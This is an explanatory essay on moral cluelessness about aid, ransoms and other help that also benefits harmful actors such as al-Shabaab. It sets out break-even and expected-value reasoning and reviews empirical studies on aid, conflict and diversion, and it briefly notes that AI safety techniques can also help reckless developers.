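# Cluelessness about indirect effects when help also reaches a harmful actor

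## The problem of help that also reaches a harmful actor

Some actions do the good they are meant to do but also strengthen someone who does harm. Aid agencies, families of hostages and AI researchers can all face a choice about whether to take such actions. The benefit is usually immediate and easy to see. The harm depends on what other people decide to do, and in some cases nobody can tell whether the further effects are good or bad overall. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. It poses a problem for the rule, which most people accept in some form, that one should help when helping does more good than harm.

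Somalia is a well-documented case. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group allied with al-Qaeda, controls much of the country's south and centre and taxes what moves there. *Talking to the other side* (Jackson and Aynte, 2013) draws on more than 80 interviews with aid workers, civilians and former al-Shabaab officials. It reports that the group charged relief agencies as much as $10,000 to register and sometimes added taxes on particular projects. Aid money can also reach al-Shabaab without any agency paying it directly. Former members and Somali intelligence agents told CNN (2018) that displaced people spend cash from the United Nations on food, and that the merchants who truck the food in pay al-Shabaab at roadblocks. Most of the testimony about payments by agencies comes from the 2010s, but experts interviewed for U4's *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a literature review, said that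 many agencies were still paying in 2026 and called it an "open secret".

A ransom benefits a harmful actor more directly. The Critical Threats Project, which follows militant groups, reports that seven Somali aid workers were abducted in the Bay region on 15 July and released on 24 July, after al-Shabaab received ransom payments. U4 describes what may be the same kidnapping, in which the captors demanded $200,000 for seven people, but it found no confirmation that anyone paid. If someone did pay that sum, the money helped free seven people and also went to an armed group.

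Safety research on artificial intelligence can raise the same problem. For example, a laboratory might publish a technique that makes AI systems less likely to give out dangerous instructions. A careful developer could use it to make its product safer, but a reckless developer could use it too. Fixing its product's worst failures could then win the reckless developer more customers and lead it to release its next, more powerful system earlier than it would otherwise have dared.

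### Effects and their alternatives

The direct effect of an action is its effect on the people or outcome that the helper sets out to help, such as the meal, the captive's return or the safer product. Every other effect is indirect, including whatever third parties do because of the action. A harmful actor is a person, group, firm or state that creates more harm or risk for others when it gains resources or abilities, whatever its intentions. The reckless developer may sincerely want its systems to be safe, but it is still a harmful actor if its growth endangers people.

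Aid can bring a harmful actor benefits other than money. Jackson and Aynte describe al-Shabaab as a group that saw itself as a government in waiting, and for such a group, controlling aid agencies was also a way to show civilians that it had something to offer. Duncan McLean, who helped to manage Doctors Without Borders' work in Somalia, told PRI (2013) that its hospital outside Mogadishu treated anyone who was injured, including al-Shabaab fighters. He expected some of the aid to serve unintended ends, and thought "it would be naïve to consider otherwise". Indirect effects can also be good. For example, a wage from a relief project might keep a young man from joining al-Shabaab for its pay.

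Whether an effect is positive or negative is its sign, and a sign only makes sense against an alternative. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, makes this explicit. What counts is the difference between the course of events that follows from one act, $A_1$, and the course that would have followed from another, $A_2$. With $V$ for the goodness of everything that follows, the quantity of interest is

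$$\Delta V = V(A_1) - V(A_2).$$

The harm done by paying a toll to an armed group depends on what the group would have had, and done, if the convoy had not travelled. The amount of the toll does not by itself measure that harm.

In Somalia, for example, al-Shabaab expelled 13 Western aid organisations in 2011, during the country's worst famine in two generations, and tried to replace their relief with its own, according to *Empty wind* (Jackson and Mubarak, 2026). It disbanded its famine committee within a fortnight. U4 cites evidence that compulsory donations and taxes fund the group's relief efforts. So when an agency leaves, al-Shabaab loses the agency's fee and has to decide whether to provide relief itself. It might take more from local people to pay for that relief, or it might spend nothing and let people go hungry, perhaps losing some of their loyalty. Each response is a different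 $A_2$ and gives a different answer to what the agency's presence added.

Whether the effect of help is positive or negative also depends on what else the helper could have done. Sending food along a taxed road may be much better than sending none, but somewhat worse than sending the same food by a route with no checkpoints.

### Expected value

Helpers rarely know what outcome their help will have, so they need a way to compare actions with uncertain outcomes. The standard way is to compare their expected value, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

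Take an invented convoy. It will certainly save 100 people who would otherwise starve. An armed group takes a toll on it, and there is one chance in ten that the toll pays for an attack which would not otherwise have happened and which kills 300 people. If the convoy stays in the depot, it saves nobody and funds nothing. Counting every life equally, sending it leads to one of two outcomes relative to keeping it back: 100 lives better, with probability 0.9, or 200 lives worse, with probability 0.1. The expected value is

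$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times (-200) = 90 - 20 = 70.$$

The figure of 70 lives is the average that a very long run of such convoys would save. No single convoy saves 70 lives on balance, but the figure still measures how good the gamble is in a single case. If the probability of the attack rises to 0.4, the sum becomes $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (-200) = -20$, and sending the convoy is the worse choice, even though the food, the toll and the viciousness of the group are unchanged.

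By the same arithmetic, the mere possibility of a terrible result matters little. *Cluelessness*, an introduction to the subject by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses the popular worry that a rescued child might become the next Hitler. The chance is so low that it barely changes the expected value, and the child might equally become the next Norman Borlaug, an agronomist whom 80,000 Hours credits with saving hundreds of millions of lives.

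Comparing two acts is a little easier because only the differences between their outcomes matter. Greaves makes this point against the philosopher Fred Feldman, who argued that people know even less about expected values than about actual results. Feldman assumes that comparing two acts requires estimating the expected value of each, which would mean appraising two entire futures. Greaves replies that whatever would happen either way cancels out. In the convoy case, this lets us ignore everything in the rest of the war that the food and the toll don't change, though they may change a great deal.

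### Better in fact and better on the evidence

"Was it better to send the convoy?" can mean two things, and people often switch between the two meanings. On Greaves's definitions, one act is objectively better than another, as far as consequences go, if its actual consequences are better. It is subjectively better if its expected value is higher, given the agent's degrees of belief when deciding.

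The objectively better option can easily differ from the better choice given the evidence. Suppose the helper sends the convoy when the chance of an attack is one in ten, and the attack happens. Sending it was objectively worse, by 200 lives, but was still the better choice given what anyone knew that morning. If the helper had sent it when the chance was four in ten and no attack had happened, sending it would have been objectively better but the worse choice given the evidence.

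Hindsight only partly settles the objective question. Greaves points out that an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody observes the latter. After a bombing, investigators may be able to show that the group had collected tolls on relief food that month. It is much harder to show that the bombing would have failed without those tolls, since the group had other money.

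If subjective betterness depends on whatever the helper believes, a helper can make any project look good by being optimistic about armed groups. Greaves mentions an alternative reading, which uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports instead of the agent's own degrees of belief. The difference hardly matters for most of her paper. It matters more to an agency defending its choices to donors, because under the alternative reading the agency can't use wishful thinking as an excuse. But this reading assumes that the evidence supports some definite probability, which the problem of cluelessness puts in doubt.

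### Size, estimation and responsibility

In arguments about aid and armed groups, people tend not to distinguish between how large the harm is, whether anyone can estimate it, and whether the helper is responsible for it. A reassuring answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a reassuring answer to the others.

A payment that is large for an aid agency can be small for the armed group that receives it. One study that U4 cites found that al-Shabaab normally taxed aid organisations at 30% of their operational budget, though agencies could bargain this down. But Jackson and Aynte judged that taxes on aid agencies made up only a small part of the group's tax system, and U4 repeats an estimate of up to $150 million for its annual revenue. A $200,000 ransom would be about 1/750 of that total, though this is only a rough comparison because the ransom demand and the revenue estimate come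 from different years. According to the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2713 (2023)* (2025), checkpoints and extortion bring in "more than enough revenue" to fund the insurgency. If so, an extra dollar may add rather little violence. But the Panel was describing total revenue, not the effect of an extra dollar, and 1/750 of the harm al-Shabaab does in a year could still include several deaths.

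There is little evidence from which to estimate the harm. U4 reports that a recent review found no quantitative data from which to trace trends in Somali aid diversion. Agencies keep quiet about payments for fear of counter-terrorism law. Interviews fill the gap, but they show how diversion works much better than they show how common it is. The UN Panel could not examine in detail how al-Shabaab raises, moves or stores its money, because its finance expert started work only on 17 October 2025, two weeks before the reporting period closed. More staff and more time could fill gaps like these, but no audit could establish what the group's commanders would have done over the next ten years with slightly less money.

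A leaked 2023 UN investigation reportedly found diversion at all 55 of the camps for displaced people that it sampled. Camp managers, local officials and aid staff were taking the money. According to the press account that U4 cites, the investigation did not mention al-Shabaab as taking part. The diversion is a serious loss to the people in the camps, but it is poor evidence of how much aid reaches terrorists, though readers could easily take it as a measure of that when better figures are missing.

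Responsibility for a payment is separate from the damage it does. Suppose two men each give an armed group $10,000, one at gunpoint to get a food lorry through, the other because he admires the cause. The group can buy the same bullets with either payment, but hardly anyone would judge the two men alike. Jackson and Aynte write that aid agencies arguably faced an "impossible choice" between accepting al-Shabaab's conditions and leaving the people under its rule without help. That bears on whether paying makes an agency complicit, but not on how much damage the payment does. A fee's legal status can also differ from one set of rules to the next without any change in its effects. The UN Security Council has exempted payments necessary for urgent humanitarian aid from its freeze on al-Shabaab's assets, but U4 notes that such fees may still breach laws against financing terrorism.

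This is why the objection "it also helps bad people" settles so little. Someone who makes it has pointed to one indirect effect and suggested that it is negative, which may well be right. But the objection is true of the invented convoy both at odds of one in ten, where sending it is the better choice, and at four in ten, where it is the worse one. The person objecting has not said how large the effect is or what the harmful actor would have had anyway, nor shown that the size could be found or that the helper is to blame. "It saves lives" is also true in both cases and settles just as little. The direct benefit can be very large. The 2011 famine killed more than a quarter of a million people and was concentrated in territory that al-Shabaab controlled. But nobody observed what would have happened with more aid, so the number of those people it would have saved is uncertain.

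Philosophers worried about weighing indirect effects before any of these cases arose, and their worry was not at first about harmful actors. G. E. Moore noted in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that to judge an act right or wrong, we need some assurance that its remote effects will not reverse the judgement we would make from its near ones. J. J. C. Smart, writing in 1973, compared remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond. In 2000, James Lenman developed the worry into a full objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences alone. As *Clues for consequentialists* (Burch-Brown 2014) summarises his claim, people are so ignorant of most consequences of their actions that consequentialism can give them no guidance. Greaves (2016) argues that the problem affects any plausible moral theory, since all of them give consequences some weight. She distinguishes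 simple cluelessness, where each unforeseeable effect is as likely to follow from one act as from the other, from complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. An agency at an al-Shabaab checkpoint can be in the same position, with specific reasons to think that its presence prolongs the war and others to think that its absence would be worse.

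## When the harm outweighs the benefit: the break-even calculation

An agency with good reasons both for and against providing help can still make some progress with arithmetic. Suppose a charity runs a clinic in territory that an armed group controls. To compare the good with the harm, the charity needs to know how much the clinic helps its patients, how much the group gains from it, what share of that gain the group would have got anyway, and how much harm the group does with the rest.

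### The four terms

The direct benefit, $B$, is how much better off the patients are than they would have been without this clinic. If another charity would have opened one in the same town, $B$ is small however busy the wards are.

The harmful actor's gain, $g$, is everything the armed group gets from the clinic. CARE's *What not to do*, part of the charity's emergency toolkit, warns that parties to a conflict can steal, tax or divert aid and so fund more violence. Gains other than money, such as treatment for wounded fighters, are hard to express in dollars, and a careful calculation would give each its own term. For simplicity, the armed group here gets only money from the clinic.

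The group would have obtained some of that money without the clinic, perhaps by charging the same fee to a trader who wanted the building. Replacement, $r$, is the share it would have obtained anyway, so the clinic adds only $g(1-r)$. People often discuss replacement in connection with careers, as MacAskill (2013) does in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, and it is easy to misuse. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) criticizes, among other things, taking a harmful job and reasoning that the harm doesn't matter because somebody else would have done it. Replacement only establishes that the person's true impact is smaller than it looks. Ignoring the harm altogether would require $r = 1$, and pointing out that somebody else would have paid rarely establishes that.

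How the group would have replaced the money also matters. If it would have forced local farmers to cover the missing fee, then $r$ is high, but the clinic has also spared the farmers a tax. The charity should count that benefit separately.

The last term is the harm rate, $k$, the harm the group does with each extra unit of gain. It isn't the group's total harm divided by its total income, since a group that is just short of the money it needs for an attack may do a great deal of harm with one more dollar.

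Putting the terms together gives

$$\text{net value} = B - g(1-r)k.$$

The benefit $B$ and the harm have to be measured in the same unit, such as years of healthy life. Choosing that unit involves a moral judgement about how to compare patients with victims of violence.

### The break-even harm rate

The clinic breaks even when its net value is zero, which means $B = g(1-r)k$. Provided the group gains something it would not otherwise have had, dividing both sides by $g(1-r)$ gives the break-even harm rate:

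$$k^* = \frac{B}{g(1-r)}.$$

The clinic does more good than harm exactly when $k$ is below $k^*$. So the charity may not need to know the value of $k$, as long as it can tell whether $k$ is below $k^*$.

Governments use the same method for other problems. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, has officials work out "switching values", the values at which an option would stop being worth the money. If a benefit has no price, officials can calculate how much it would have to be worth for the project to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that likely.

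From 2009 to 2012, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. His paper *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) gives a hypothetical example of a clean-water rule that costs $200 million and has benefits that nobody can price. If the rule would modestly improve twenty small and unremarkable bodies of water, each improvement would have to be worth $10 million for the rule to break even, which is hard to believe. If it would substantially improve 200,000 of them, some very large, each improvement would have to be worth only $1,000. In both cases, an official can make a sensible decision without finding out what clean water is worth.

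### A constructed example

The numbers for the clinic are invented. It gives its patients 100 extra years of healthy life, so $B = 100$. The armed group collects $20,000 in fees, and counting in thousands of dollars makes $g = 20$. It would have raised half of that anyway, so $r = 0.5$ and the clinic adds $10,000 to its funds. The break-even harm rate is then

$$k^* = \frac{100}{20 \times 0.5} = 10,$$

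or ten healthy years lost for every extra $1,000.

Now suppose the charity's best researchers can say only that $k$ lies between 2 and 40. If $k$ is 2, the net value is $100 - 10 \times 2 = +80$. If $k$ is 40, it is $100 - 10 \times 40 = -300$. The break-even rate, $k = 10$, lies inside this range, so the clinic could be well worth running or could do much more harm than good.

Better information about replacement could settle the matter, even if the charity learns nothing more about $k$:

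| Replacement | Extra gain | Break-even harm rate | Net value if $k = 2$ | Net value if $k = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | +80 | −300 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25 | +92 | −60 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 100 | +98 | +60 |

If the group would have raised 95% of the money anyway, the clinic does more good than harm at every harm rate in the range. Any share above 87.5% would be enough. The charity still has no idea whether an extra $1,000 for the group causes the loss of two healthy years or forty, but it doesn't need to know this to tell that the clinic's net value is positive.

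When the break-even rate falls inside the range, it is tempting to ask whether $k$ is more likely to be above or below it. That can give the wrong answer. Go back to $r = 0.5$, and suppose there are three chances in four that $k$ is 2 and one in four that it is 40. The harm rate is probably below break-even, but the expected net value is

$$0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times (-300) = -15.$$

In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, the legal scholar Daniel Farber warns against deciding only on whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. There may be a small chance that the harm exceeds that point by a large margin.

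Farber also doubts that people can set reliable bounds. Agencies turn to break-even analysis when they can't make a good single estimate, and he thinks it may be too optimistic to expect them to estimate the highest and lowest plausible values any better. He thinks agencies failed to anticipate disasters such as the use of passenger jets as weapons and a tsunami that leads to a nuclear meltdown. He admits that his examples are anecdotes, but the worry applies to the bottom row of the table. The clinic's benefit outweighs the harm there because the range stops at 40. A one-in-ten chance that $k$ is 1,000, because the fee happens to pay for the missing part of a large bomb, would wipe out the whole benefit on average.

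### Why multiplying averages misleads

A natural shortcut is to estimate the average replacement and the average harm rate separately and put both into the formula. This works if the two are uncorrelated. In general, though, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together:

$$E[(1-r)k] = E[1-r]\,E[k] + \operatorname{Cov}(1-r,\,k).$$

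Suppose the charity doesn't know whether the armed group is rich or poor and thinks the two equally likely. A rich group has many other sources of money, so $r = 0.9$, and it has already bought most of the weapons it can use, so $k = 2$. A poor group has few other sources, so $r = 0.1$, and it is desperate for ammunition, so $k = 18$. The average of $r$ is 0.5 and the average of $k$ is 10. Multiplying the averages suggests that the clinic exactly breaks even:

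$$100 - 20 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.$$

But the harm is $20 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 4$ if the group is rich and $20 \times 0.9 \times 18 = 324$ if it is poor. The average harm is 164, so the expected net value is −64. The shortcut is wrong because the clinic's money adds the most to the group's funds when the group is poor, which is also when each dollar does the most damage.

The error can also go the other way. A rich group might be better organised and get more violence out of each dollar, making $k$ 18 for the rich group and 2 for the poor one. Then the harm is 36 in both cases and the expected net value is +64, even though all the averages are the same as before. To get the sign of the net value right, the charity has to estimate replacement and harm together for each kind of group it might face.

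### Help shared between a protector and a harmful actor

Some help reaches two sides that push the same risk in opposite directions. Take another invented case, in which a charity gives radios to village watchmen so that they can warn people of raids, and some of the radios end up with the raiders. The watchmen are protectors, meaning that their gains lower the risk. Let $x_P$ be the number of radios they have that they would not otherwise have had, and $x_H$ the same number for the raiders. If each extra radio prevents $p$ deaths in the watchmen's hands and causes $k$ deaths in the raiders' hands, then

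$$\text{net value} = p\,x_P - k\,x_H,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$\frac{x_P}{x_H} > \frac{k}{p}.$$

Say the watchmen gain 30 radios and the raiders 10. If each watchman's radio prevents one death and each raider's radio causes one, the gift saves 20 lives on balance. But raiders with radios might coordinate attacks on villages whose watchmen are asleep, and each of their radios might cause four deaths. The gift would then cause ten more deaths than it prevents, even though the watchmen still gain three times as many radios as the raiders.

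So "it helps the good side more" is an incomplete argument. It works if the risk depends only on the protector's lead over the harmful actor, because a unit of gain to either side then changes the lead by the same amount, and $p = k$. Otherwise, we also need to know what each side does with its gain. This also applies to a safety technique that both careful and reckless AI developers can use.

The protective effect can also be absent. In *Unintended Consequences*, Collier and Hoeffler (2007) used worldwide data for 1960 to 1999 to study what drives military spending. They found no deterrent effect of a bigger army on the risk of civil war. They also found that countries spend more when their neighbours do, so strengthening one army can lead to a regional arms race. In the formula, $p$ would be zero for civil war, and the neighbours' response would belong in $k$.

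### Money that aid sets free

Aid can strengthen a harmful actor even when all of it is spent as intended. Suppose a government has budgeted $10 million for hospitals and a donor then gives it $10 million for the same purpose. The government can build the hospitals with the donor's money and buy tanks with its own. An audit would still show that every donated dollar was spent on hospitals. Economists call aid fungible to the extent that recipients can use it to free their own money for other things.

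To allow for fungibility, $g$ has to include the money that aid frees for harmful uses, as well as whatever the harmful actor steals or taxes. In the clinic example with $r = 0.5$, suppose that without the charity's clinic, the armed group would have spent $10,000 on a smaller one of its own. Now it spends that money on fighters. If it would not otherwise have found this money for its fighters, the extra gain rises from 10 to 20, and the break-even harm rate falls from 10 to 5. Fungibility also reduces the benefit of the charity's clinic, because the group's own clinic would have done some good. If the group's clinic would have provided 40 healthy years, the charity's clinic adds only 60, and the break-even rate falls to 3.

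If the group would never have built a clinic, however, it has no clinic budget to free. Likewise, an agency's food frees al-Shabaab's money only if the group would otherwise have paid for relief itself.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2010) relied partly on fungibility to uphold a ban on giving "material support" to designated terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted, among other things, to teach the PKK, a Kurdish insurgent group, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The majority held that even support for peaceful activities "frees up other resources" for violence and gives a group legitimacy that helps it recruit and raise money. The majority called whether such groups keep their peaceful and violent activities separate "an empirical question", and accepted Congress's finding and the government's evidence that they don't.

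That evidence is a good reason to think that cash given to the PKK's charitable side could end up buying weapons. It is a weaker reason to think that free lessons in international law free up any money, since the PKK might never have paid for them. The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on freeing up money, but it concerns a different gain, with its own size and harm rate. The Court only had to decide whether Congress could ban the support, and it didn't estimate the size of either gain.

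*Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?* (Langlotz and Potrafke, 2019) examined whether development aid to governments raised military spending in 124 recipient countries from 1975 to 2012. A simple correlation can't settle this, because donors may cut aid to a country that rearms, or give more to an ally at war. The study therefore used changes in aid that were unrelated to the recipient's military plans. When a donor's government is divided among more parties, its aid budget tends to change, and this affects regular recipients most. After accounting for outliers, the study found no effect on military spending across all the countries, but aid did raise military spending in countries that depended on aid and were prone to conflict.

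Earlier results conflict. Collier and Hoeffler found that when aid rose by one percentage point of GDP, military spending as a share of GDP rose by about 3.3 per cent. Langlotz and Potrafke doubt that this effect is causal. To isolate the effect of aid, Collier and Hoeffler used recipients' political, cultural and geographic closeness to major donors, but that closeness may affect military spending directly, since a country close to a powerful donor may keep a smaller army because it expects protection. According to *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid*, a 1998 study by Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu concluded that aid is fungible but found no evidence that it raises defence spending. Aid can be fungible without paying for weapons, because a government can use the money it frees to cut taxes or build roads.

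The average across 124 countries is somewhat reassuring for donors to peaceful countries, but donors to poor countries at war should pay more attention to the result for aid-dependent, conflict-prone states. Neither result is much of a guide to armed groups, which publish no budgets and may never have planned to provide the services that aid agencies offer.

### What the calculation leaves out

If nobody can put bounds on a term, the charity can use the break-even rate to see what it would need to find out, but not to decide what to do. Sunstein calls the result a "conditional justification". The clinic is worth running if an extra $1,000 causes the loss of fewer than ten healthy years, but this is little help to a manager who has no idea whether it does.

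If we treat every value in the range as equally likely, the sign of the expected net value depends on how we describe the range. With $r = 0.5$ and $k$ spread evenly between 2 and 40, the average harm rate is 21 and the expected net value is −110. But we can also describe the same range as the amount of extra money that leads to the loss of one healthy year, which runs from $25 to $500. If every amount in that range is equally likely, the average harm rate is about 6.3 and the expected net value is about +37. The charity has the same information about the group in both cases. Some philosophers conclude that the charity should not settle on one probability distribution.

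The formula also counts any unlisted effect as zero. For example, the clinic may draw families into the line of fire, or persuade the group to let vaccinators in. At $r = 0.95$, the clinic's worst listed result is +60, so an overlooked harm of 61 would make the total negative. At $r = 0.5$, an overlooked benefit might make the clinic worthwhile. The charity could add a term for the effects it has overlooked, but it would not know whether that term should be positive or negative.

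## Aid, ransoms and purchases of freedom: what has been measured

Economists have tried to measure the effects of two ways that help reaches a harmful actor. Armed groups and officials can divert aid meant for others. Ransoms and similar payments go openly to the harmful actor and reward the act that made them necessary.

### Food aid and civil war

Armed groups have often profited from relief. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, collect several cases. During Nigeria's civil war in the late 1960s, the rebel leader Odumegwu Ojukwu let aid into Biafra only on his own planes, charged the agencies for the flights and filled the spare space with arms. In the former Yugoslavia, the UN refugee agency gave Serbian forces 30% of the value of its aid so that the rest could reach Bosnia. Such cases can't establish the average effect of food aid, because uneventful deliveries attract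 little attention.

A simple correlation can't show whether food aid causes conflict either, since war can attract aid or drive donors away. Like Langlotz and Potrafke in their study of military spending, Nunn and Qian therefore looked for changes in aid that were unrelated to events in the recipient country. The US government supports its farmers by buying wheat at a set price. After a good harvest it has a surplus, and it ships much of that abroad as food aid the following year. How much wheat a poor country receives therefore depends partly on the weather in America. If food aid causes conflict, then conflict should rise after good American harvests, especially in countries that regularly receive American food. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

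They applied this to 125 countries from 1971 to 2006 and counted a country as having a civil conflict in any year with at least 25 battle deaths. For a country that received American food aid every year, an extra million tons of American wheat meant about 3,580 more tons of aid the next year. It also meant a rise of about 0.91 percentage points in the chance of civil conflict, compared with a country that never received any. If the extra aid explains the whole rise, the effect of 1,000 tons is

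$$\frac{0.91}{3.58} \approx 0.25 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The average country received about 27,600 tons a year, which on this estimate makes civil conflict 7 percentage points more likely than no aid would. That is a large effect, since the average chance of civil conflict in a given year was 17.6%. Food aid had little effect on whether conflicts started, but it made them last longer. The evidence was clearest for smaller conflicts, and the effect seemed to be confined to countries that had recently had a civil war. These findings are consistent with armed groups living off stolen food. The estimate is a net figure, so it already allows for any conflicts that aid prevented by relieving hunger.

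Even if the estimate is right, food aid may still do more good than harm. An increase of 0.25 percentage points per 1,000 tons amounts to one extra year of civil conflict for about 390,000 tons of wheat, which would have cost around $108 million at 2008 prices. At 200 kilograms per person, that much wheat would feed almost two million people for a year, though some of them would have found food anyway. A year of civil conflict can kill 25 people or many thousands, and drive others from their homes. Judging whether the wheat was worth sending would require estimates of both the hunger it prevented and the harm the conflict did, and the study measured only the chance of conflict.

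The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.43 percentage points per 1,000 tons, so the harm at the top is about five times that at the bottom.

### The objection from cassette tapes

A more serious doubt is whether the method measured an effect of aid at all. In the same data, the simple correlation between food aid and conflict is slightly negative and statistically insignificant, so the whole finding depends on the wheat harvest being a good instrument.

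Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, argue against treating Nunn and Qian's 36 years of data as 36 separate experiments, one for each harvest. American wheat production rose and then fell over the period, and so did conflict in the developing world. If both changed slowly, the data may contain only one or two separate episodes, and two slow trends can easily coincide by chance.

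Christian and Barrett illustrated the danger by using worldwide sales of music cassettes as an instrument for food aid. Cassette sales also rose and fell over those decades, but they don't cause civil wars. In a simplified version of the analysis, the cassette instrument gave a positive and statistically significant "effect" of food aid on conflict, and the estimate was more precise than the one from wheat.

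Christian and Barrett acknowledge that anyone who tries enough variables can find a meaningless correlation. So they also created 1,000 fake instruments, each varying randomly from year to year, and ran Nunn and Qian's analysis with each one. A worthless instrument should produce estimates that aid reduces conflict about as often as estimates that aid increases it. In the version that compares regular with irregular recipients, only 23.8% of the fake instruments produced an estimate that aid reduces conflict.

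This bias arises because the method divides the instrument's relationship with conflict by its relationship with aid. Suppose aid and conflict rise and fall together over time because wars attract aid. A fake instrument that happens to rise with conflict will also rise with aid, and one that happens to fall as conflict rises will also fall as aid rises. Both relationships have the same sign in either case, so dividing one by the other gives a positive effect. The influence of war on aid, which the method was supposed to remove, therefore produces the result.

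Nunn and Qian tried to guard against this kind of problem by comparing regular recipients with irregular ones in the same region and year, so that a trend common to both would cancel out. Christian and Barrett reply that the trend wasn't common to both, since conflict rose and fell strongly among the regular recipients and hardly at all among the least frequent ones. Nunn and Qian also checked that their result held when they accounted for whether a country had been in conflict the year before, but that check didn't remove the bias in Christian and Barrett's simulations.

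Comparing year-to-year changes instead of levels did remove it. When Christian and Barrett did this with the real wheat data, in the version of the analysis without the regular-irregular comparison, the estimated effect was about as large as before but negative, and no longer statistically significant.

This leaves the average effect of American food aid on civil conflict unknown. Christian and Barrett say that their cassette result doesn't show that food aid is harmless. An analysis of year-to-year changes discards a lot of information, so it could easily miss a real effect. An agency that wants a harm rate shouldn't use either 0.25 percentage points per 1,000 tons or zero.

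Better evidence is scarce. Christian and Barrett cite Zürcher's 2017 systematic review of research on development aid and violence, which identified 9,413 relevant studies. Only 19 of them had a plausible way to separate cause from correlation, and most of those compared places within a single country.

### An aid programme that insurgents attacked

One study of that kind comes from the Philippines, where the government ran a large anti-poverty programme, KALAHI-CIDSS, with World Bank money. The programme gave villages grants for small building projects that the villagers chose. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province could join. Municipalities just inside the cut-off are much like those just outside it, so a sudden difference in violence at the cut-off is probably due to the programme.

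Crost, Johnston and Felter (2014), in *Aid Under Fire*, found that municipalities that barely qualified for aid suffered many more conflict casualties than those that barely missed out. In a working version of the paper, Crost, Felter and Johnston (2012) estimated from the Philippine military's own incident reports that eligibility led to between 0.07 and 0.11 extra casualties per municipality per month over the three years of the programme. The average in their sample was 0.078, so casualties roughly doubled.

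If the effect was the same in all 184 municipalities that took part, the programme led to between 470 and 720 extra casualties. With a budget of $180 million, that is one extra casualty for every $250,000 to $380,000 budgeted. These totals may be too high, because the comparison is only reliable near the eligibility cut-off, and the poorer eligible municipalities further from it had fewer casualties.

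Most of the extra casualties came in the six months before the programme officially started, when officials were explaining it to residents and no grants had arrived. This timing is surprising if we expect insurgents to fight over aid money. During those six months there were between 0.25 and 0.39 extra casualties per municipality per month. Once the programme was under way, the estimated effect was five to ten times smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Insurgents started most of the incidents, and government forces suffered most of the casualties.

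Crost and his co-authors suggest that the insurgents were trying to sabotage the programme because its success would have won support for the government. Several municipalities dropped out, or lost their place because the agency running the programme feared for its staff. The insurgents may also have attacked to extort a share of the money. But violence involving ordinary criminal gangs didn't rise, which somewhat favours the sabotage explanation, since gangs have as much use for money as insurgents do.

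If sabotage is the right explanation, the break-even formula would leave out the harm completely, because it includes only what the harmful actor does with its gains. The insurgents may have gained nothing, and may have killed people because they expected to lose from the aid. An agency could set off this kind of violence even if its grants were impossible to steal.

Arcand and colleagues (2010), by contrast, used newspaper reports and found that the Philippine programme reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. The military's records cover far more incidents, which is a good reason to trust them more. Crost and his co-authors also looked for signs that soldiers had moved from neighbouring municipalities to eligible ones and taken the fighting with them, and found none.

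The result may not carry over to other kinds of aid. Berman and colleagues found that small projects funded by the US Army in Iraq reduced violence under certain conditions. Crost and colleagues point out that insurgents there had little warning of the projects and that soldiers were already operating nearby. The Philippine programme was announced long in advance and run by civilians. Crost has also reported suggestive evidence that cash transfers to poor households reduced violence.

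### Aid that ends up in offshore accounts

Officials can divert aid too. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, found that when aid arrived in countries that depend heavily on it, those countries' foreign bank deposits rose sharply in offshore centres known for secrecy but not in other financial centres. The result held when they allowed for wars, natural disasters and financial crises, which could bring in aid and raise deposits without any theft.

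The increase in deposits averaged about 7.5% of the aid, which would be $750,000 on a $10 million grant. The share tended to be higher where aid was larger relative to the economy. The true loss could be greater, because stolen money spent at home never shows up in an offshore account.

This is one of the few direct estimates of how much powerful people gain from aid, but it doesn't measure the harm rate. Money in a secret account isn't buying weapons, though it might later pay for a militia or a rigged election, or just for a villa. A donor who multiplied the 7.5% by a harm rate taken from an armed group would be combining unrelated numbers.

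### How far ahead the measurements reach

Studies like these can show how recipients respond in the near term. The Philippine study follows municipalities until 30 months after the programme's planned start, and Nunn and Qian relate each year's aid to conflict in the same year. More years of data would help a little, but both studies compare places that got more aid with places that got less, so an effect that reaches both equally would still not show up.

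The measured effect of the Philippine programme was clearly bad, but its later effects together could be good or bad. Suppose the programme had made the government more popular across whole provinces and so ended the insurgency five years sooner. Violence would have fallen on both sides of the cut-off, and the study would have measured only the early attacks. It would also have missed the opposite case, in which insurgents everywhere learned from the attacks that they could frighten off development projects.

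Two well-known criticisms of aid concern effects of this slower kind. The philosopher Larry Temkin makes the first in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). Peter Singer had argued that people in rich countries should give to the poor for the same reason that a passer-by should pull a drowning child out of a pond. Temkin takes the duty to help seriously but doubts the comparison. Nobody makes money from the pond rescue, whereas aid often goes to places where the people in power helped cause the need, and it can enrich them or keep them in office. Temkin also draws on the economist Angus Deaton, who argues that a government funded from abroad has less reason to answer to its own citizens.

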